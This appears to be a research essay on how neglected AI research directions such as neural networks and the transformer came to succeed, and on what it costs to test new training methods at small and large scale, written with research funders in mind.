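By 1971, according to Transformer, most of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge as explicit rules. MacKenzie (2026) notes in *AI's Scale* that neural networks also often performed worse than mainstream machine-learning techniques. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a leading supporter of neural networks, recalled that other methods "worked a little bit better" and that his side blamed its own algorithms. He later concluded that the main problem had been that the networks were too small.

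Most of the algorithms were decades old when they succeeded. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which search every part of an image for the same small patterns, date from 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported this work through much of the lean period. Hinton became a fellow of its first programme, on AI and robotics, in 1987, and also received money from Canada's science research council. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew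 Ng, and its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. CIFAR gave the programme about $10 million over those ten years. By comparison, Hooker cites an estimate that a single training run of GPT-3 cost more than $12 million.

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. They trained it on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom. MacKenzie reports that its error rate was 40 percent lower than that of the best conventional rival.

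AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, so its basic design was more than twenty years old. One change since then was the supply of data. A team led by Fei-Fei Li at Stanford had recruited about 49,000 online workers to label the millions of pictures in the ImageNet collection, and AlexNet trained on about 1.2 million of them.

The hardware also changed. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be computed separately. An ordinary processor does these operations a few at a time, while a graphics processor (GPU), designed for video games, does thousands at once. Hooker reports that in 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another group handled the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

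AlexNet also used a few newer methods. Its units output zero for a negative input and passed a positive input through unchanged. The output of older units flattened out at large inputs, which left gradient descent with almost no slope to follow, so networks with the newer units learned faster. Dropout switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which made it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures.

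Both sides can cite AlexNet as evidence, because a neglected direction won, but only once it had enough data and compute. Much more money for neural networks in 1990 might have achieved little, because neither the chips nor the data existed. The small grants kept a group of experts together until a decisive test became cheap to run. In 2008, four years before AlexNet, CIFAR renewed the programme while the results were still disputed. A funder using sequential halving, which drops the weaker half of the options after each round, could easily have cut the programme.

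The revival cost far more than the $10 million, though, because universities paid most of the researchers' salaries, other funders paid for ImageNet, and people who bought video games paid for the development of the chips. The programme's members also did not foresee which method would win. In 2006 Hinton's group had renewed interest in deep networks by first training them one layer at a time as restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of energy-based model. AlexNet did not use this step, and researchers soon dropped it. CIFAR had backed the right people and the right broad idea without having to pick the right technique.

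It would be harder for a neglected direction to win with so little compute today, because current methods have a far larger head start than AlexNet's conventional rivals had. According to MacKenzie, a typical research project used no more than about eight graphics chips until about 2014. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, and even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about a million over ten years.

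### An upset against a large incumbent

Machine translation is a closer precedent, because its dominant method was already running at large scale. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts the history. Around 2005, the leading systems translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from existing translations, and chose fluent wording by counting how often short sequences of words occurred in a large body of text. That year, Franz Och of Google presented results from a system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled. Researchers in the audience feared that their work had become pointless.

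Scaling then kept improving the statistical systems for about a decade. Some researchers tried to improve on them by building in grammar or meaning. These methods often helped when data was scarce, and Google tested the promising ones at full scale, but Saphra and colleagues conclude that none of these methods lasted.

Other researchers tried neural networks. In 2006 one group built a translation system around a neural language model, but the idea gained little support for almost ten years. In 2013 another group revived a design from 1997 in which one network encodes the source sentence as numbers and a second network produces the translation from those numbers. Further advances followed, and within about two years neural systems trained on GPUs dominated the annual translation contests. Google Translate switched to neural systems in 2016, and research on the old method soon faded. The transformer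 came out of this research on neural translation.

Google's smooth curve showed how much another doubling of the data would improve results with the existing method, but not that a different method would have a better curve. Scaling laws for language models have the same limitation.

But Google adopted the new method and kept its lead. Who ends up using a better method matters a great deal to an investor hoping that a small laboratory will overtake a large one, but not to someone who cares only about finding better methods.

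### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential reading of this history is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He draws on four cases to argue that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on more computation.

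| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge meant to reduce the need for search | Search, combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
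| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks with very little built in |

Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually plan as if the available computation were fixed, which makes their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use the extra computation then perform better, and the hand-built parts often become a hindrance.

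In *Reflections on 2025*, the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie describes spending months at Oxford designing elaborate network architectures, only for a simple system with far more pretraining compute to beat them in early 2021. He also found the same idea about the importance of computing power in a 1976 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" favours methods that keep improving as computation grows, and names two such families, search and learning. This claim is more general than an argument for putting the whole budget into larger language models, which is how people often cite it. Evolutionary search, meta-learning and energy-based models could all qualify. The lesson counts against a new direction whose advantage comes from hand-coded knowledge, but has little bearing on one that learns more from each unit of compute.

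The cases also give little reason to expect that today's leading methods will stay ahead. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on human knowledge, and then deep learning beat the statistical models. A funder in 2005 who decided to scale what was working then would have funded larger statistical models rather than deep learning.

Sutton's account has weaknesses as evidence. Sutton chose the four cases to illustrate the point and did not look for cases where expert knowledge won. The winning systems also contained human insight. As Sutton acknowledges, modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton also doesn't specify how long "in the long run" is, so the lesson can be true and still be a poor guide to spending a three-year budget.

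Language models are an awkward case because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn mostly from text that people wrote. In the 2019 essay, Sutton wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called language models partly a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. He also objected that predicting what a person would write gives a model no goal in the world and no way to find out whether an action was right.

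The objection applies most strongly to pretraining. The reinforcement learning that now follows it lets a model try things and learn from the outcome, at least where a program can check the answer. If that stage keeps growing in importance, language models may come closer to what Sutton wanted without researchers changing direction.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker offers a different explanation of why some research ideas succeed. They win the "hardware lottery" by suiting the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but had trouble getting parts made precisely enough. About a century later, engineers had to rediscover many of his ideas.

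For decades, the available hardware and software suited neural networks poorly. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows the millions of multiplications a network needs. Some engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to implement. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because the available tools suited it.

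A funder should therefore treat an idea's failure on unsuitable hardware as only weak evidence against the idea. Some neglected directions may also look worse today than they are, because chip designers have spent years optimising for the matrix multiplications that current networks use. According to Hooker, developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. If a direction needs its own chip, that amount is part of the cost of testing it.

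*The Hardware Lottery* appeared in 2020, and others have since applied its argument to language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it over several steps. This example is not very convincing, since many text-diffusion models are transformers and their parallel drafting suits GPUs well. The paper also points out that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that researchers can pursue immediately.

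For a funder with a fixed budget, suitability for existing chips is a real advantage, even if it is an accident of history. A method that would be twice as good on hardware that doesn't exist doesn't help someone who has to buy hardware this year. Hooker's argument supports paying for flexible chips and software that make unusual ideas cheaper to test. But it can't show which ideas would have succeeded with better tools, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to model.

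Hooker has since argued more directly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that scaling is running out. Dubach summarises the essay's evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Small models on a public leaderboard of open models have repeatedly overtaken larger predecessors. Hooker also points out that scaling laws predict pretraining loss much more reliably than performance on real tasks.

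These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor measure of quality, but they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula of six times parameters times tokens, the smaller model used about a fifth of the larger one's compute. All four models are transformers trained by gradient descent, so this reduction came from refining the current approach. It is evidence for careful refinement, but it gives a funder almost no evidence about neglected directions.

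In February 2026 Hooker said that laboratories were "seeing saturation in the architecture" (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed body of code has fallen much faster since early 2026, which suggests that progress in pretraining has not stalled. Hooker's startup, Adaption Labs, is trying to build systems that adapt to each task without expensive retraining. One of its methods picks from a set of small, separately trained add-ons to steer a large main model. If that works, it would make pretrained models more useful, and laboratories that already have the best ones could adopt it quickly.

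### Directions that did not win

Many research directions other than neural networks had able supporters, generous funding or both, but did not lead to today's AI. Histories of neural networks can therefore make persistence look like a more reliable strategy than it is.

Expert systems were the commercial form of symbolic AI. Researchers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote hundreds of rules. The rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words. Some expert systems were valuable, and one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But people had to write and maintain every rule, so the cost rose with the complexity of the task, and the systems broke easily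 in situations their designers had not expected.

In 1982, Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project to pursue related ideas. It spent about $400 million on the project over ten years, roughly forty times what CIFAR spent on its neural programme. The engineers built parallel computers designed for logic programs, which they hoped would reason over large stores of knowledge. The machines worked, but the project fell well short of its goals for AI. Ordinary processors also improved so fast that they soon overtook the project's machines, a problem that Hooker describes for special-purpose hardware in general at the time.

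The failures of expert systems and the Fifth Generation project do not clearly count against breadth. Expert systems were part of symbolic AI, which was the mainstream approach, while neural networks were the alternative. They are therefore an example of a mainstream approach reaching its limits, which critics of scaling expect to happen again. The Fifth Generation project is better evidence about how much to invest in an approach before testing it. Japan committed to a large programme, with its own hardware, before small tests had shown that larger machines would make logic programs more intelligent.

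Capsule networks are a clearer case of an alternative that did not succeed. Hinton and two colleagues introduced a version in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects poorly and can recognise an object's parts without accounting for how they fit together. A capsule is a group of units whose output represents both whether a part is present and how it is positioned. Capsules for parts each predict the position of the whole object and send their output to that object's capsule when their predictions match, so a nose and a mouth count as a face only if they are in the right places.

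Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they had an error rate of 10.6 percent, while the best conventional networks were already below 4 percent. Hooker cites a 2019 paper in which two Google researchers found that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, so the hardware lottery may have hurt them. Another explanation, based on Sutton's argument, is that capsules built in human ideas about vision that simpler networks with more data did not need. Nobody has run the large experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

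### What a fair count would need

People remember AlexNet because it won. They rarely write popular histories of learning methods that small groups pursued for twenty years without result, so a list of famous neglected ideas greatly overrepresents the ones that succeeded. Hindsight also makes those ideas seem more promising than they looked at the time. In 2004, a sensible reviewer could have rejected neural networks because other methods gave better results.

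Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* lists CIFAR's neural programme as one of 14 that the institute was running, and Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls it CIFAR's most notable success. That success alone may have justified the cost of all 14. But "one in 14" is not an estimate of how often a neglected AI direction succeeds, because the institute's programmes cover subjects as varied as gravity and consciousness.

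The estimate of p, the probability that a given neglected direction becomes a leading method, depends heavily on the missing number, which is the total count of neglected directions. Suppose a historian can name three that became leading methods. If there were 30 in all, p is 0.1, but if there were 300, it is 0.01. If a winner is worth a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, as in the worked budget, a funder could justify spending up to about a fifth of the budget on a first test when p is 0.1, but only about 2 percent when p is 0.01.

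To count fairly how many neglected directions succeeded, a historian would start with a list chosen without hindsight, such as every learning method presented at the main AI conferences in 1990, or every grant a funding agency awarded that year. The historian would define success before looking at the results, and would have to decide whether an idea counts if a rival direction absorbed it. Restricted Boltzmann machines are hard to classify because they helped revive deep learning and then fell out of use in the field.

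The count would also need to include costs and dates. About four decades passed between the perceptron's decline and AlexNet, and a direction that succeeds after forty years is worth little to someone who expects AGI within ten. The count would need the same data for favoured directions, because a low success rate for neglected ideas is no argument against them if extra money for the favoured ones achieved even less.

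Machine translation comes closest to such a comparison, because the alternatives competed on the same task in the same period. Of three broad alternatives to the statistical approach, the two based on grammar and meaning failed to displace it, and neural networks succeeded. But this result comes from a single field, which historians chose because something dramatic happened there.

Even a careful count could be too pessimistic. A count made before GPUs would have listed neural networks as a failure, and some of today's failures may succeed with better chips or more data. Historians should therefore separate directions that lost in a proper test from those that never had one. Losing a proper test is a reason to lower the estimate of p for similar ideas. When a direction was never properly tested, this mostly shows that a decisive test was too expensive at the time, and a funder can reasonably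 return to the idea when the price falls.

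## Where past efficiency gains came from and what they cost to find

The history of AI gives a rough idea of how often neglected research directions succeed, but little evidence of how much it costs to test them. Language-model research provides better evidence, because researchers have estimated how much more efficient training became, traced part of the gain to particular changes, and added up the compute used for the papers that introduced them. A few changes seem to account for most of the gain. The most important one took very little compute to discover, but its benefit was largest in training runs far bigger than its inventors could afford.

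### The 22,000-fold estimate

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used the published results of hundreds of language models to estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every 8 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other figures, one a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

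Although the estimates agree, they depend on assumptions, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of these could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. One known problem is that models with more compute also tended to be more efficient, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this might cut the measured progress about tenfold. Funders also can't use a trend fitted to past models to identify which ideas produced the gain.

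### What experiments could account for

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure by measuring individual improvements. They removed one improvement at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the signals before each layer's computation instead of after it. Replacing a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) with the widely used AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5 percent difference.

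If these gains and the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with a transformer are multiplied together, the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with the example of a modern car with a Model T engine. It might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

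Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. The gains they measured separately for data and model recipes multiply to about 44-fold. But when they measured the two together, efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. A laboratory that combines many small refinements will probably gain less than their separate results suggest.

Some improvements were too hard for Gundlach and colleagues to test, so they took figures from the literature. They counted a threefold gain from better data, a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Even with these included, the total was only about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

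### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some improvements help more in larger runs. In their experiments, the LSTM's scaling exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer.

A difference in exponents produces a scale-dependent gain. Suppose the LSTM uses compute C and the transformer needs only C′ to reach the same loss. Setting the two scaling laws equal makes C′ proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), so the compute-equivalent gain is

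C / C′ ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how laboratories divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The old rule wasted little compute at the model sizes OpenAI had tested, but the waste grew as laboratories applied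 it to larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

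The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a log scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

On this account, much of the gain in efficiency came from one idea becoming more valuable as training compute grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves in efficiency by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers, if the gain from mixture-of-experts is fixed at twofold. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress may have amounted to about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver over ten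 years.

The extrapolation covers a roughly 65,000-fold increase in compute, from the largest transformer trained to the 2023 figure. That transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

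Other choices could bias the result in either direction. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on long texts. The twofold gain for mixture-of-experts may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

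The 88 percent is therefore a rough number, but the conclusion that a few changes dominate is plausible. That conclusion is the best quantitative support for broad exploration, because the largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with the transformer, and no known refinement of LSTMs produces a similar gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. But the transformer is only one example, and its value depended on scaling. Researchers would have gained much less from it if they had kept their training runs at 10^16 FLOP.

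### What the discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how many chips the researchers had.

About half of the innovations needed less compute than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took roughly 10^21 FLOP. About half also needed no more computing power than eight H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, including models trained only for comparison, and ran on one machine with eight older chips. A machine with eight H100s, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could repeat all of that work in about three and a half hours.

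Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Including them understates the compute needed to develop a new learning method, because researchers have to train a model to test it.

Innovations have also become more expensive to find. Among those that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The growth may not mean that good ideas have become harder to test, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to. The compute in leading training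 runs grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year, so the cost of an innovation fell as a share of what the largest laboratories spend, though the rising cost is discouraging for university groups.

Barnett's figures cover only successes, which is their most serious gap for a funder. Published papers leave out many failed attempts, and Barnett's list excludes ideas that never reached Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. If one idea in 20 works, a funder who can't tell in advance which will work must pay for about 20 tests for each success.

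*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested 19 modifications of the transformer, nearly all of which other researchers had reported as improvements. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two were clearly better than the ordinary model after a correction for the number of comparisons, and five were clearly worse. One of the two better ones then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, a change to attention called Softpick, had raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.3 to 49.2 percent at the smaller size. By the usual formula, training every model once at that size takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in total, roughly 80 times the compute used for the transformer paper.

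Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, which probably favoured the ordinary transformer. Some of the models that performed worse might have done better with their own settings, but finding those would have taken even more compute.

Barnett's totals also leave out most of the follow-up work that shows whether an idea still works in large models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an interview in which the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A laboratory about to spend $100 million on a training run needs strong evidence before it changes its methods. For a funder, the cost of testing an idea includes this follow-up work and may be much larger than the cost of the original paper.

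### Would a cheap test have found the transformer?

Training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 240,000 times as much compute as the transformer paper used. Yet according to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the transformer's value appeared only in runs much larger than its inventors'. This may suggest, but does not show, that the field was lucky and that a slightly smaller test would have missed the transformer's value.

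The measurements suggest that a small test would have clearly shown the transformer was better than the LSTM. A transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, one 40,000th of the paper's total, matched an LSTM trained with nearly eight times as much. Without later refinements, a 2017-style transformer still had about a sixfold advantage. One small test would not have shown that the advantage would one day be several hundredfold, but tests at two or three sizes would have shown it growing.

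However, Gundlach and colleagues ran this test with hindsight. They knew that a transformer was worth tuning, and they could use eight years of experience with it. A team trying the idea for the first time could easily have chosen a bad learning rate and given up.

Forethought argues that a discovery like the transformer would not have gone unnoticed for long. If nobody had invented it by 2026, even a very poor version would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, instead of 1,000 times. More compute makes ideas whose advantage grows with scale easier to notice. This favours scaling, since a laboratory with a large budget would need less skill to recognise a good method. But somebody would still have to try the method, and until then every large run would waste most of its compute.

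The transformer was also an easy case because it was ahead at every size tested. Another method could have the same advantage in its exponent but start from further behind. Suppose it does not match the current approach until 10^21 FLOP. With the exponents above, it would be about 52 percent as efficient at 10^20 FLOP, and most reviewers would reject it, yet at 10^25 FLOP it would be 13 times as efficient. A funder could still identify it by also testing at 10^18 FLOP, where it would be only about 14 percent as efficient. The rise from 14 to 52 percent would reveal the better exponent, even though the method was less efficient in both tests.

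Exploratory tests should therefore measure how a method's advantage changes with size. For a method like the transformer, several small tests would use a tiny share of a frontier compute budget, and by the budget rule even a very small chance of a tenfold gain would justify that spending. The researchers' time would cost more than the compute. This approach fails if small tests show the wrong trend.

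### How well small tests predict large runs

Small models have a poor reputation as guides to large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause is careless tuning. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, choosing training settings at random. The best results showed no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, a visible one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune well, because 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

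Lourie and colleagues then returned to the old question of whether a transformer should rescale its signals before or after each layer's computation. The field took nearly three years to settle on rescaling before. They reached the same answer from runs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. By their figures, these runs used as much compute as about five runs of a billion-parameter model. Rescaling after, the older arrangement, was harder to tune at every size and scaled worse over the range they tested.

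Their extrapolations were much less reliable. The small-scale laws worked well for models about ten times larger. At larger scales, the prediction depended mostly on the estimated loss floor, which varied widely from sample to sample. If each design had its own floor, the older one appeared to overtake the newer one eventually, but if both had the same floor, the newer one stayed ahead. A funder can therefore use small tests to decide which methods deserve a medium-sized test, but not to predict how they will compare at a million times the compute.

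#### Optimizers and the case of Muon

Optimizers are the best-studied example of small-scale gains that may not last. AdamW sets a separate step size for each parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each table of parameters as a whole. The gradients for a table can be written as a sum of patterns, some strong and some weak. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that a few strong ones don't dominate training.

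Keller Jordan and other enthusiasts developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Each run takes less than an hour, so it uses at most about 10^19 FLOP. Within a year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The contest probably helped by giving competitors a reason to tune the existing method as well as they could, so any new method had to beat a strong baseline.

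Academic papers on new optimizers often used a weaker baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training about twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer was twice as fast as recipes like this one. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned AdamW and ten rivals at several model sizes, and no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, performed about as well as AdamW.

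The advantage also shrank as models grew. Muon and a similar optimizer called Soap were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Muon was best when data was limited relative to model size, but Soap overtook it when there was much more data.

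Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the shrinking advantage comes from the way researchers choose settings for larger models. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers use a rule to carry settings over from small models, and the best rule differs between optimizers. They worked out rules for Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the wrong rule was used.

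They also explain why such comparisons are sensitive to small tuning errors. When the scaling exponent is as low as 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to about a 40 percent difference in compute, so a slightly poor learning rate can hide the whole benefit of a better optimizer.

Moonshot's use of Muon at a trillion parameters counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion, but it isn't a controlled comparison, and the company may have had other reasons for its choice. At best, Muon shows that a few enthusiasts with cheap tests can find a real improvement to frontier training. But it is a refinement, and its 1.4-fold gain is far smaller than the tenfold gain in the worked budget. Laboratories could also adopt Muon without changing the rest of their method, which made it unusually easy to move from a small contest to a very large model.

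#### Gains that disappear, reverse or arrive late

Some small-scale results do fail to hold for larger models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited dataset during training. With 35 million parameters, 36 passes through text derived from Wikipedia gave a lower loss than 24, but in a model little more than twice that size, with 80 million parameters, 24 passes were better by a clear margin of 0.139.

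Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this. Of the nine modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters, those that had beaten the ordinary transformer in the small test still beat it and the rest still did worse, but the ranking of the seven promising ones changed almost completely. The small test could be used to separate good ideas from bad ones, but not to pick the best.

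A gain that fades as models grow may also have a fixable cause. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training with smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Two standard features of the transformer were suppressing the gain, and it returned when the researchers dealt with both. Alternatives to the current approach could easily have the same problem, since researchers usually test them inside a recipe that others have spent years fitting to the transformer.

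A small test can also miss a gain that a large one shows. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's signals with those of the three tokens before it. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs hid the benefit. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, models with Canon layers reached the same score on a broad knowledge test with about 30 percent less data. The small test used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 20 times the total for the transformer paper, but still missed the gain because a 30 percent saving is much harder to detect than an eightfold one.

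Allen-Zhu had earlier found the benefit of Canon layers with a different kind of small test, training models with under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks. Each task was designed to measure one skill, such as combining several facts. A run cost 100 to 1,000 times less than conventional training. The large runs cost roughly $100,000 each. If tests like these also work for ideas that their designer didn't invent, they could make exploration much cheaper without relying on a long extrapolation.

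Artificial tasks can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary scores don't show. Some of Allen-Zhu's non-transformer models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, yet could not reliably find a fact in their input after 500 unrelated tokens. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues replaced a standard part of attention, the loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. These results cast doubt on Lourie and colleagues' assumption that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. The assumption may be safe for small refinements, but a funder comparing very different methods should test abilities directly.

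### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The most important recent gain came from training done after pretraining, so the figures above do not include it. Laboratories use reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Forethought judges that the technique probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A model that reasons at length also uses more compute for every answer, in addition to the compute used to train it.

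Researchers had known the basic method of reinforcement learning for decades, but it needed a good language model to work well because it can only strengthen successes that occur. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, the chance is 96 percent. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes this point about recent models, which pretraining had made good enough to earn some reward from the start.

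Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, which would be difficult because the gain also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

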